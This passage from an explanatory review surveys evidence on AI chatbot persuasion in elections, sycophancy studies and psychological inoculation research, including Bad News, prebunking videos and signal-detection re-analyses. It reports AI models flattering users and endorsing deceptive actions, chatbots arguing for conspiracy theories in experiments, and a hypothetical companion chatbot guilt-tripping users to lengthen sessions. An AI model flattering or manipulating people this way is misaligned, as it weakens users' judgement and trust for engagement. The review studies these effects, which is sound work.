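A slant in such answers can come from outside the company. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that campaign strategists have begun publishing more material online in formats that chatbots are more likely to draw on, such as bullet points, in the hope of more flattering answers.

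These logs come from one company, which has an interest in how people see its product, and users of other chatbots may behave differently. The logs also record only what people asked, so nobody can tell from them whether an answer changed a vote.

### The case for doubting that AI persuasion matters much

Sceptics argue that persuasiveness is of little use without listeners. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls it the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the difficult one. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving is modest because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which AI does not eliminate.

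Campaigns used chatbots to text voters during the 2026 midterms. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that can hold thousands of these conversations in a day, recording voters' concerns and sometimes trying to change their minds. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that in one campaign only 1.7% of the voters who received such texts replied. Of those, 10% to 20% kept talking for an hour or more, or two to three of every thousand voters contacted. Even if everyone who replied had moved by 13 points, as in the comparison with expert persuaders, the average shift across all the voters contacted would have been 0.2 points.

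Tadepalli's other evidence is less direct. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and Republicans did badly. Polls also underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas late AI persuasion for the Republicans should have made polls overestimate them. But many things decide an election, and Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements. AI-generated advertisements are also different from conversations with a chatbot. Tadepalli adds that none of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject gained a real audience, but the report covered only operations that OpenAI had caught, and successful ones may be harder to catch.

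Low expectations are also consistent with past research on campaigning. An earlier analysis that Kalla co-wrote, covering 49 field experiments, found that contact from campaigns had minimal persuasive effects in American general elections. The stealth effect on attitudes to basic income was about as large as the effect of campaign advertisements on how favourably people view a candidate.

A deeper form of scepticism, best known from the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, holds that people are good at rejecting bad arguments. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) consider this view in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, but their results fit it poorly. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. The chatbots could raise belief substantially as well as lower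 it. Participants whose chatbot argued for the conspiracy rated it as more informative, and trusted AI more afterwards, than those whose chatbot argued against it.

Some of the results give more support to the sceptics. Large changes in belief were more common when the chatbot argued against a conspiracy theory than when it argued for one, and a later correction could undo the effect of arguing for one. Because participants were uncertain to begin with and were assigned their conversations, the experiments do not show that people would choose to use conspiracy chatbots. They do suggest that people are protected from persuasive chatbots in everyday life mostly because they spend little time discussing politics with them, rather than because they are especially good at spotting bad arguments. That protection would weaken if people began to rely on chatbots for political information.

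The usual reply to the sceptics is that small shifts can decide close elections, and Velez and colleagues accept this. Suppose 30% of voters use one company's chatbot, and it moves one in a hundred of them from No to Yes on a ballot measure. The Yes vote rises by 0.3 points and the margin by 0.6, enough to change a very close result. This is a reason to watch the companies with the most users, but the experiment gives only weak support for a shift of one in a hundred, because its estimate for the hypothetical vote could not be distinguished from zero. The experiment also concerned an issue on which views should be easy to change, and a company would have to run the scheme for weeks without anyone exposing it.

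Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, agrees that AI systems probably do not yet outdo professionals in the real world, but stresses that this is hard to know. Besides winning arguments, his definition of persuasion includes building relationships and shaping people's emotions and preferences, which most of the evidence about elections leaves out.

### Flattery

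A chatbot can influence people without taking a political position, for example by being sycophantic. Users like sycophancy, which gives it a great advantage over the slanted remarks about basic income.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) provides the main experimental evidence. It first compared 11 leading models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 50% more often, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. For example, if people approved of 40 out of 100 actions, the models would approve of 60.

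The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments measured intentions, so they do not show how many people later repaired their relationships.

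The simulations of chatbots trained on user feedback used other programs in place of users, so they could not show what real people prefer. These results show that real people preferred the chatbot that made them less willing to put a conflict right. A developer who trains on such preferences will reward flattery without intending any harm. This supports the strong claim better than anything in the political experiments, because the same influence that weakens people's judgement also earns good ratings.

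The same incentive could shape companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner. If a company rewards its chatbot for longer sessions, the chatbot might learn to respond to a goodbye by complaining about being left alone, because some users would then stay longer. The company would count the extra minutes as engagement, whether people stayed out of enjoyment, guilt or annoyance. To tell these reasons apart, researchers would have to vary the reply at random and ask people why they stayed.

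The difference between experiments and logs also matters for claims that chatbots make people lonely. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week trial in which Fang and colleagues assigned people to use a chatbot under different conditions. The assigned conditions made no significant difference. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and more likely to use it in problematic ways. Heavy use may have caused this, but lonely people may equally have sought out the chatbot. The trial cannot show which, because the researchers did not assign how much people used the chatbot. Four weeks may also be too short for dependence to develop.

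Users' own reports are milder on the whole. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines online discussions in which many users found flattery irritating rather than harmful, particularly when it delayed the answer they wanted. They worried more about chatbots that agreed with everything, and described them endorsing bad advice on home repairs or worsening their anxiety about their health. About 1.4% of the discussion concerned something like addiction, including accounts from people who had come to depend on ChatGPT's approval. Such discussions are a poor guide to how common the problem is, because people who take a chatbot's praise at face value have no reason to complain about it.

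## How psychological inoculation works and what laboratory trials found

Psychological inoculation, the best-studied method of making people resistant to persuasion, comes from experiments that the American psychologist William McGuire ran in the early 1960s. He worked with "cultural truisms", beliefs that nearly everyone in a society holds and hardly anyone attacks, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth after every meal. McGuire thought that people protect their beliefs mainly by avoiding arguments against them. Someone who has never heard a case against brushing their teeth is very sure of the practice but does not know how to defend it. McGuire compared such a person to someone raised in a germ-free environment.

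### McGuire's experiments

In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, McGuire (1961) had 168 students at the University of Illinois read essays of about 600 words on four health truisms, which concerned toothbrushing, penicillin, yearly visits to the doctor and yearly chest X-rays to catch tuberculosis. He told the students he was developing a test of analytical thinking and had them underline the crucial clause in each paragraph, partly to hide his real purpose.

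Some essays attacked a truism with two detailed arguments, and others defended it. A *supportive* defence gave two reasons for the belief, for example that yearly check-ups catch illnesses early. A *refutational* defence raised two objections, for example that check-ups for everyone would overwhelm medical facilities, and explained what was wrong with them. At the end, the students rated their beliefs on a scale from 1 to 15.

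Students who read nothing about a truism rated it 12.44 on average. Reading an attack on it with no defence lowered the average to 9.94. The table gives the averages for students who read a defence before the attack.

| Defence before the attack | Attack with the refuted arguments | Attack with new arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | – | 10.54 |
| Refutational | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 11.51 | 11.25 |

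The attack alone lowered belief by 2.50 points. When students had first read a refutation of the same arguments, belief fell by only 0.28 points, so the refutation prevented about 89% of the drop. The supportive essay prevented 24%, which could be chance, even though it had raised belief to 13.48 before any attack, more than any other defence. Making people more confident in a belief therefore did little to protect it.

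The refutational essay gave no protection against new arguments. This matters because nobody can refute every possible argument in advance. Two earlier experiments had found good protection against new arguments, but they had left two days or a week between the defence and the attack, while in this one the attack followed immediately. McGuire suggested that people who read a refutation realise their belief is vulnerable and look for reasons to hold it, which takes time. A supportive essay supplied those reasons at once, and adding one to the refutation prevented about half the damage from new arguments. His explanation fits the results well, but he added the part about timing only after seeing them.

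The early reports gave too little statistical information to calculate how large the effects were. In *Sixty Years Later* (2023), Fransen, Mollen and colleagues therefore repeated McGuire's first inoculation experiment, which he ran with Papageorgis. The 679 Dutch students in the final analysis read an inoculation, a supportive essay or nothing about each of two truisms, the value of antibiotics and the importance of investing in education. Two to seven days later, they read an attack. The inoculated students resisted it better than both other groups.

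The study's exclusions may have made inoculation look more effective than it was. The researchers measured students' belief in the truisms after the first essay and excluded 188 whose belief was too weak. If reading objections had weakened some students' belief, the most easily swayed members of the inoculation group would have been missing from the second stage.

### Threat and refutation

Researchers now usually describe inoculation as having two components. The first is *threat*, the realisation that one's belief is vulnerable and may come under attack. An explicit warning or an unexpected objection can create this realisation, which is meant to motivate people to prepare. The second is *refutational pre-emption*, in which people encounter weakened versions of the opposing arguments together with answers to them. This gives them material for arguing back and an example of how to do it.

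Threat isn't enough by itself to produce resistance. *Inoculating Resolve* (2022) tested whether inoculation messages could protect people's New Year resolutions against the temptations and excuses that usually lead people to break them. The messages created the expected sense of threat but did not make people's attitudes, confidence or intention to keep the resolution more resistant.

Most studies have had better results. A 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains found a positive effect overall. It also found that inoculation protected people against arguments it had not mentioned as well as those it had, which is more encouraging than McGuire's result from a single session. But as Fransen and colleagues point out, some of the individual studies found no effect or a negative one, and only about half compared inoculation with a supportive message, which gives reasons for a belief instead of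 refuting objections to it. There is therefore less evidence that inoculation works better than a supportive message than that it works better than nothing. The meta-analysis also left out all of McGuire's experiments because his reports lacked the necessary statistics.

Protection may extend to topics that the inoculation did not cover. *Examining the Blanket of Protection Conferred by Inoculation* (2016) tested people on three such topics. On two of them, inoculated people argued back more and changed their attitudes less than a control group. Arguing back appeared to be the main reason for the protection, which suggests that people had learned the habit of doing so as well as a set of specific answers.

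Inoculations differ in what they target. *Issue-based* inoculation refutes particular claims, such as a false statement about a vaccine. *Technique-based* inoculation teaches people to recognise a method of misleading, such as quoting a fake expert, whatever the subject. Inoculation can also be *passive*, where people read or watch someone else's refutation, or *active*, where they produce something themselves. McGuire and Papageorgis had some students write and others read, and the two versions had similar results.

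### Warnings without a refutation

Forewarning means telling people beforehand that someone will try to persuade them, or which position that person will take. It takes less work than inoculation because nobody has to write a refutation. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) reports two meta-analyses of forewarning experiments, one of attitudes measured before the message and the other of attitudes measured after it.

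Before people heard the message, warnings had the opposite of their intended effect. Across 20 studies, people who expected to hear an argument against their view shifted towards that argument by 0.37 standard deviations. They shifted most when they expected the speaker to be an expert, and hardly at all when they expected someone like themselves. If the experimenter then cancelled the message, the shift mostly disappeared. Wood and Quinn think people were protecting their self-image, since someone who already half agrees cannot feel gullible when the argument persuades them.

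Once people had heard the message, warnings reduced its effect but did not eliminate it. In 17 studies, people who were warned were 0.38 standard deviations less persuaded than those who heard the same message without a warning. A general warning that someone would try to change their mind worked about as well as one that named the topic and position. In seven studies that also had a group with neither warning nor message, people who received both still ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to the persuader's position than that group.

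The protection from a warning depended on people thinking before they heard the message. In two experiments from 1977, Petty and Cacioppo warned students about a coming message and had them write down their thoughts while they waited. After hearing it, these students were about 0.75 standard deviations further from the persuader's position than students who had heard nothing. The warning had no detectable effect in three studies that kept people busy with another task between the warning and the message.

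Warnings also worked only when people cared about the subject. In some experiments, researchers told students that their university would introduce a new policy, such as a compulsory final exam, either immediately or years later. Across the six experiments that varied personal stake in ways like this, warnings reduced persuasion by 0.92 standard deviations when the stake was high and by 0.01 when it was low. Someone scrolling quickly through posts on subjects that hardly affect them has little motive or opportunity to prepare a defence, so these results give little reason to expect a brief warning on a feed to help much.

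Wood and Quinn left out inoculation studies and included only warnings that came within 15 minutes of the message. Their figures therefore cannot show whether inoculation works better than a warning, or how long a warning's effect lasts.

### Knowing what persuaders do

People also learn about persuasion from ordinary life. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how consumers learn what advertisers and salespeople want, which tactics they use and how to deal with them. Consumers use this knowledge to judge both products and the people selling them.

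A central idea in the model is a "change of meaning", in which people respond differently to an action once they see it as a persuasion tactic. *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)*, a reader's summary of the model, gives the example of Instagram influencers. Their followers took their posts for friendly recommendations until they learned that companies paid for some of them, and then saw the same posts as advertisements.

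Persuasion knowledge builds up over a lifetime, whereas inoculation is a short treatment designed to produce resistance. Recognising a tactic also changes a person's response without necessarily making them resist. For example, a customer may see that a saleswoman is flattering him, admire her skill and buy the coat anyway.

People also don't always use what they know. The textbook notes *Persuasion and attitude change* report that Campbell and Kirmani (2000) found that whether consumers infer a persuader's motives depends on how readily those motives come to mind and how much spare mental capacity the consumers have. This agrees with the finding that distraction removes the benefit of a warning.

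### The Bad News game

Technique-based inoculation is meant to bring such knowledge to mind before people need it. It suits misinformation particularly well because much misleading content mixes some truth with a manipulative technique, leaving no single false claim to refute.

The best-known active version is Bad News, a free online game that takes about 15 minutes. Players take the role of someone who spreads misinformation and learn six common techniques by earning points for using mild versions of them. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) tested the game in two experiments with 2,188 people. Players became more resistant to real misinformation that had spread widely on social media and used the same techniques. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation*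 (Appel, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) applied the game format to false claims about vaccines.

The researchers recruited participants on the website of the game Bad News. People who look for a game about fake news may be more interested in the subject, and more willing to learn, than those who never would. The game also works only if people play it to the end.

### A video from warning to refutation

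A video demands less effort, and platforms can show it in advertising space. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) reported the first large set of laboratory trials, which tested five short videos on 6,464 people. The videos covered emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false choices between two options, scapegoating and attacks on a person instead of their argument. People who watched them became better at recognising these techniques and at telling trustworthy content from untrustworthy content. They also became more confident in their judgements and made better decisions about what to share.

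Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Tune in to the prebunking network!*, made and tested six more. Their video about conspiracy theories lasts around 90 seconds and follows the inoculation recipe closely:

1. It defines a conspiracy theory as a belief that some hidden but influential group is behind an unexplained event.
2. An exclamation mark appears with the warning "Watch out, you are being targeted right now!"
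3. The narrator gives a small dose of the technique, telling viewers that "they" have traced their online behaviour and are manipulating them into watching this very video.
4. The refutation follows. The narrator explains that the story created the illusion of a secret plot by shady people, and that such stories appeal to people most in times of fear and uncertainty.
5. The video ends by reminding viewers to look out for conspiracy theories online.

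The example is a little awkward because, if the video ran as an advertisement on a large platform, software might well have chosen its viewers by their past behaviour, making part of the supposed conspiracy theory true. The researchers acknowledge that real conspiracies happen, such as Watergate, and say they object to stories that encourage distrust without evidence. But it is much harder to judge in 90 seconds whether a story does this than whether it sounds like a conspiracy.

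### Better detection, but less consistent discernment

Biddlestone and colleagues tested three videos on 1,583 people in Britain and three on 1,603 Americans, split about evenly between Republicans and Democrats. Each participant watched one of the videos or, in the control group, a video about freezer burn. They then saw invented social media posts and rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed that each was manipulative. Some posts used one of the techniques, and the others covered the same subjects without it.

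These ratings give two measures. *Detection* rises if people give manipulative posts higher ratings than before. *Discernment* is the gap between their ratings of manipulative and honest posts. Suppose someone rates manipulative posts at 5 and honest ones at 3. If a lesson raises both ratings by half a point, detection rises but discernment stays at 2, so the person is no better at telling the two kinds apart.

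The table gives each video's effect on posts that used the technique it taught, in standard deviations compared with the control group. "Whataboutism" means deflecting criticism by pointing to another person's faults. Moving the goalposts means demanding new evidence once the old demand has been met, and a straw man is a distorted version of an opponent's argument.

| Technique taught | Gain in detection | Gain in discernment |
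|---|---|---|
| Polarising language | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Conspiracy theories | 0.30 | 0.17 (could be chance) |
| Fake experts | 0.21 | 0.02 (could be chance) |
| Whataboutism | 0.22 | 0.16 (could be chance) |
| Moving the goalposts | 0.23 | 0.04 (could be chance) |
| Straw man | 0.29 | 0.23 |

All six videos improved detection, but only two reliably improved discernment. The video about moving the goalposts also made people rate honest posts as more manipulative, by 0.19 standard deviations. The gains in discernment from the videos about conspiracy theories and whataboutism were not much smaller than those from the video about polarising language, so these two videos may have had a real effect that the experiments were too small to establish. In an exploratory analysis that accounted for differences between individual posts, five of the six videos improved discernment, although three of those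 results were only just statistically significant.

Biddlestone and colleagues also looked for *cross-protection*, meaning better judgement of techniques that a video had not taught. The polarisation video improved discernment of posts with fake experts by 0.22, while the video about fake experts hardly changed it. The straw man video improved discernment of whataboutism by 0.37, more than twice as much as the whataboutism video did. Some videos may just have been better made, or viewers may have learned to be more careful in general and remembered little about the particular technique.

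The experiments also cannot separate the effect of a video's warning from the effect of its refuted example, because the control group's video contained neither. A third group that saw only the warning would have helped to separate them.

Finally, participants rated the posts soon after watching, and the question prompted them to look for manipulation, which a real feed does not do. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) accept that inoculation helps people recognise techniques when a researcher asks, but doubt that people notice them unprompted. However, in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023) showed real misinformation to 2,430 people in Britain on a simulated platform and recorded whether they engaged with it.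 Inoculation reduced engagement more than labelling posts as false did.

### How far the vaccine comparison holds

Inoculation resembles vaccination in that people receive a weakened argument before they meet the full version, may need time to build up resistance, and can lose that resistance later. The comparison suited McGuire's truisms especially well, because his students had never met the arguments against them. Few people are so unprepared on subjects such as immigration or climate change. McGuire suspected that his results would not carry over to controversial beliefs. People who know that others disagree with them already have a reason to prepare, so he expected supportive arguments to work better for such beliefs than they had for truisms.

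One of McGuire's results doesn't fit the comparison with vaccines well. Students who read the refutation after the attack ended up holding their original belief about as strongly as those who had read it beforehand (12.31 against 12.16 when the attack used the refuted arguments). For most infections, a vaccine does little for someone who is already ill. However, McGuire's experiment lasted no more than two hours, and a false belief may be harder to correct once someone has held it for months.

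Psychological inoculation also has no clear counterpart to an antibody. A doctor can test a patient's blood for antibodies before the patient is exposed to the disease, but psychologists have no comparable test. Strength of belief is not a reliable measure of resistance, because McGuire's supportive essay raised it most and protected it least. Neither is the sense of threat, because the messages about New Year resolutions produced threat without resistance. Arguing back is a better candidate, but researchers usually observe it only once the attack has begun. Antibodies are also specific to their target, whereas some of the videos helped more with techniques they had not taught than with those they had.

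McPhedran and colleagues call different forms of misinformation "variants", by analogy with viruses. Viruses mutate at random, but a persuader can find out what people have learned to resist and choose something else. A recommender system could do much the same without anyone planning it, because if users stopped clicking on angry posts, software that ranks by predicted clicks would show them whatever they still clicked on. Teaching people to recognize persuasion techniques instead of individual claims makes evasion harder, but no course can cover every technique. The most persuasive chatbots in the experiments with assigned conversations relied mainly on giving people many facts, which no course could sensibly teach the public to reject.

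Psychological inoculation also differs from vaccination because a persuader is sometimes right, whereas a vaccine targets something that is always harmful. One of McGuire's truisms was that everyone should have a chest X-ray every year to catch tuberculosis. Doctors no longer recommend this for healthy people in countries where the disease is rare, so a student who resisted the attack was keeping a belief that doctors later abandoned. Technique-based inoculation partly avoids this problem, because a straw man is bad reasoning whichever side uses it. But people can still mistake honest content for manipulation, and researchers disagree about whether inoculation improves judgement or just makes people more suspicious.

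## Whether inoculation improves judgement or only raises suspicion

Some early trials of inoculation measured only how well people detected misinformation, which also improves if they come to distrust everything. *Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020), for example, judged the game Bad News by how players rated 18 fake headlines. Other researchers have since re-analysed data from such trials with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell true from false from a general tendency to call things false.

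### Separating judgement from suspicion

The theory assumes that every headline feels true to some degree, that true headlines feel truer on average than false ones, and that readers accept whatever lies above a personal threshold. *Sensitivity* is how far apart the two kinds of headline lie in a reader's mind. *Response bias* depends on where the reader puts the threshold. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d prime"):

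d′ = z(share of true headlines accepted) − z(share of false headlines accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 40% becomes −0.25. The measure of bias, c, is minus half the sum of the same two z values, and it rises as a reader becomes more suspicious.

Suppose a reader accepts 70 of 100 true headlines and 40 of 100 false ones, and then takes one of two courses.

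| | True headlines accepted | False headlines accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any course | 70 | 40 | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| After the first course | 55 | 25 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| After the second course | 70 | 25 | 1.20 | 0.08 |

In a trial with only false headlines, the two courses would look equally good, since both cut the number the reader accepted from 40 to 25. But only the second course improved discernment. The first also made the reader reject 15 more true headlines and hardly changed sensitivity.

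The gap between the acceptance rates for true and false headlines can widen when readers only become more suspicious. Imagine a reader who accepts 93% of true headlines and 50% of false ones, becomes more suspicious, and then accepts 77% and 23%. The gap has grown from 43 to 54 percentage points, although d′, which measures how well the reader tells true from false, is 1.48 both times. Most of the true headlines were far above the reader's original threshold for acceptance, so raising it mainly excluded false ones. Suspicion can also look like better judgement in trials that measure discernment by the gap between average ratings, as Biddlestone and colleagues' video trials did.

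When people rate headlines on a scale instead of accepting or rejecting them, researchers often use a related measure, the area under the curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true headline gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

### The first re-analysis

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, searched for trials of games that collected ratings of both true and false news. Of the 41 papers they considered, five qualified. Four tested Bad News and one tested Go Viral!, a five-minute game about COVID-19 misinformation. Together they provided eight before-and-after comparisons for players and five for control groups, who played Tetris or no game.

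Discernment rose by 0.17 standard deviations among players and 0.09 in the control groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Players also became more inclined to call any headline false, by 0.57 standard deviations compared with 0.16 in the control groups, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The paper's title is more negative than its figures on discernment. Based on those figures, the games' true effect could plausibly range from a loss of about 0.2 standard deviations to a gain of about 0.4. The re-analysis therefore found no good evidence that the games improve judgement, but it could not rule out a useful improvement. Its evidence that they increase suspicion is stronger, although the researchers had not registered their plan in advance.

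Discernment did improve in the largest trial, in which 13,564 players of Bad News rated the same five headlines before and after the game. Its measure, the area under the ROC curve, rose from 0.88 to 0.91. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute the rise to the choice of headlines. The two true ones came from major news events, and players were already nearly certain of them. The trial's researchers had invented the three false ones, so players could not be sure about those. Players who had only become more suspicious would lower their ratings of the false headlines but not the true ones, which would look like better judgement. This explanation is plausible, but Modirrousta-Galian and Higham proposed it after seeing the result.

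The study of Go Viral! shows more clearly how the choice of test headlines can mislead researchers. A week after playing the game, people were better at telling true headlines from false ones, but so were people who had played Tetris. The follow-up test used different headlines, which were apparently easier.

*Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, by Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, lists seven later experiments with the real game, which gave mixed results. Among 353 Canadian students, players became more suspicious but no more discerning. In the first of the two experiments that used misinformation from real social media posts, suspicion rose by 0.37 standard deviations and discernment by 0.02.

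The main exception was a trial with 1,002 people in India, whose discernment improved by 0.45 standard deviations. Everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the improvement may have come from an easier second set. Seabrooke and colleagues ran a similar test with 150 Indian adults and gave about half of them the sets in reverse order. Discernment, measured as the area under the curve, was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. However, people who saw the sets in the original order did not improve either, so easier headlines cannot fully explain the first result. The new participants came from an online panel instead of universities, and the headlines had aged, but nobody knows whether either difference mattered.

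Seabrooke and colleagues also dismiss a gain among 516 Swedish pupils as negligible. They report that the area under the curve rose from 0.87 to 0.91, and that this was a gain of 0.06 standard deviations. These figures can't both be right, because they imply a standard deviation of about 0.67, which is impossible for scores between 0 and 1. If the pupils' scores varied about as much as those of the 13,564 players, the gain was about 0.2 standard deviations, which is small but might matter. However, the trial had no control group.

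### Earlier averages that could not settle it

*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a 2023 meta-analysis by Lu, Hu and colleagues, reports the most widely cited average in favour of inoculation. It covers 42 studies with 42,530 people and concludes that inoculation improves discernment, but only 12 of the studies measured how well people told credible from misleading content. Seabrooke and colleagues add that, for the studies included in both meta-analyses, Lu and colleagues' figures mostly show people trusting real news less after inoculation.

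The letter *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation* (Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2025) raised "serious concerns" about a meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues that the American Psychological Association had cited in a consensus statement. Two weeks before the letter appeared, Lu and colleagues had published a *Correction* (2025). They had originally reported including only randomised trials, but the correction also allows "quasi-experimental" studies, in which researchers compare groups without assigning people to them at random. Lu and colleagues said that removing the only such study gave similar results.

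A newer and larger meta-analysis, *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, covers 40 studies with 85,373 people. Its two outcomes were how credible people found misleading content and how likely they said they were to share it. Neither outcome includes ratings of accurate content, so even with this many people, the results can't show whether prebunking improves judgement or only raises suspicion.

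### Thirty-three experiments from one research group

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) answered the critics in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, using the critics' own method to re-analyse 33 experiments with 37,025 people. They found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more suspicious overall. Sander van der Linden, a co-author, had also co-written the first evaluation of Bad News.

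In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford praises the team for registering its plan and publishing its data and code, and says the result moved him towards thinking that inoculation works. But he is concerned that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If the group's false headlines all carry obvious but unrealistic signs of being false, people can learn to spot those signs without becoming better at judging ordinary news. More experiments of the same kind would make the average more precise without fixing that flaw. Stafford also cites an independent 2024 study by Hoes and colleagues that collected new data and found more scepticism without better discernment.

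### A larger pool with little inoculation in it

*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint covering 30 experiments and 30,530 people, supports the critics. It is a network meta-analysis of individual participants' answers, using shared control groups to compare treatments that nobody has tested against each other. Inoculation, media literacy training and an exercise in writing letters to elders all made people more likely to call information false, but none improved discernment.

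Financial incentives improved discernment without making people stricter. This suggests that some mistakes come from lack of effort, and a lesson in spotting techniques would not necessarily correct those mistakes.

The preprint provides less evidence on inoculation than its size suggests. According to its supplement, only 729 of the 19,260 people in the main analysis had received inoculation, compared with 5,015 who had received media literacy training. The extended analysis included 2,711 people who had received inoculation and another 1,466 who had received inoculation with feedback, together 14% of its participants. A further robustness check excluded inoculation.

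The way the researchers combined different rating scales may also have affected the result. They converted each rating to "true" or "false", treated the middle answer on scales with an odd number of points as missing, and excluded participants with missing answers. Overall, they lost 28% of participants. Trials of Bad News used seven-point scales, so this rule probably removed many of their participants, particularly those who were unsure about a headline.

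### Why the re-analyses disagree

| | Modirrousta-Galian and Higham | Simchon and colleagues | Network meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 13 before-and-after comparisons from 5 papers | 33 experiments | 30 experiments |
| Treatments | Two games | Games and videos | Several kinds, with media literacy the most common |
| Origin of the experiments | Inoculation researchers | Inoculation researchers | Literature search |
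| Discernment | No reliable gain over controls | Better | No better |
| Suspicion | Higher | Unchanged | Higher |

The first two re-analyses conflict less on discernment than their conclusions suggest. Both are consistent with a small gain, since the first was too imprecise to rule one out and the second had far more data. The network meta-analysis provides evidence mainly about media literacy.

The conflict over suspicion is harder to explain. More data can reveal a gain that was too small to detect, but it should not make a clear rise in suspicion disappear. The later experiments probably differed, perhaps because researchers had improved the treatments or chosen different headlines. Several of the early trials had only two or three true headlines, so one unusual headline could change the result. The first two re-analyses both used experiments by the same group of researchers, so the experimenters'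 independence does not explain why the re-analyses disagree.

Part of the trouble is that manipulative content is not always false. Bad News teaches players to notice polarising language, but Seabrooke and colleagues cite research that found highly polarised coverage in reputable newspapers. A player who marks down a true but inflammatory article has applied the lesson correctly, yet this counts as a mistake if the test is whether players can tell true from false. The measures also differed between trials. Participants rated how reliable each item was in the Bad News trials and how manipulative it was in the Go Viral! trials.

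On the evidence so far, inoculation seems to produce a small gain in discernment when false content uses the techniques people have learned about, and the original version of Bad News also seems to have made players more suspicious. It is much less certain whether the gain extends to ordinary falsehoods, which may use none of those techniques. It would help if researchers outside both camps tested the games and videos with a large, varied set of real headlines.

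A third team, Jan Pfänder and Sacha Altay, has planned a broader re-analysis. They registered *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024) before analysing any data, and intend to measure sensitivity and bias for many kinds of treatment. In their interim slides, *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (2025), they had processed 13 experiments, mostly on media literacy, warning labels and similar measures, and none on inoculation. They concluded that it was "not (yet) clear" whether such treatments help people tell true from false or only make them more sceptical. No final results seem to have appeared.

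### What added suspicion costs

Whether more suspicion is harmful depends on the mistakes people already make. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting False News and Doubting True News, A Meta-Analysis of News Judgments*, combined 67 articles in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of news. People rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations. They were also more prone to doubt true news than to believe false news, by 0.32 standard deviations. Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more room to increase acceptance of true news than to reduce acceptance of false news.

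Fact-checkers had already debunked the false items in these studies, and some may have been easier to spot than the misleading but partly accurate content that people also see. Still, the result means that many people start with too high a threshold, and a course that raises it further makes their more common mistake worse.

The trade-off gets worse when most news is true, as it usually is. Suppose the reader from the first example sees 950 true headlines and 50 false ones. The first course would make them reject seven or eight more false headlines, but also about 142 more true ones, or 19 true headlines for every false one. For this reader, the course would be worthwhile only if believing one falsehood did at least 19 times as much harm as rejecting one truth. That could be the case for a false claim that a poison cures an illness. The course could also be worthwhile for someone who gets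 most of their news from a source that is usually wrong. But Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out that rejecting a truth can be the more dangerous error. They consider it worse to doubt sound evidence for COVID-19 vaccines than to believe that 5G masts cause the disease.

Pfänder and Altay found excess scepticism towards headlines that favoured the other political side (0.58 standard deviations), but no evidence of it towards headlines that suited people's own politics. If a course makes people more suspicious without improving their judgement, they may apply the extra suspicion mostly to their opponents' news, though these studies did not test that.

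General warnings can also make people doubt accurate information. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite an experiment in which a warning about misleading articles on social media reduced belief in both true and false headlines. Warnings about AI persuaders can likewise make people reject accurate arguments.

### Teaching techniques without teaching distrust

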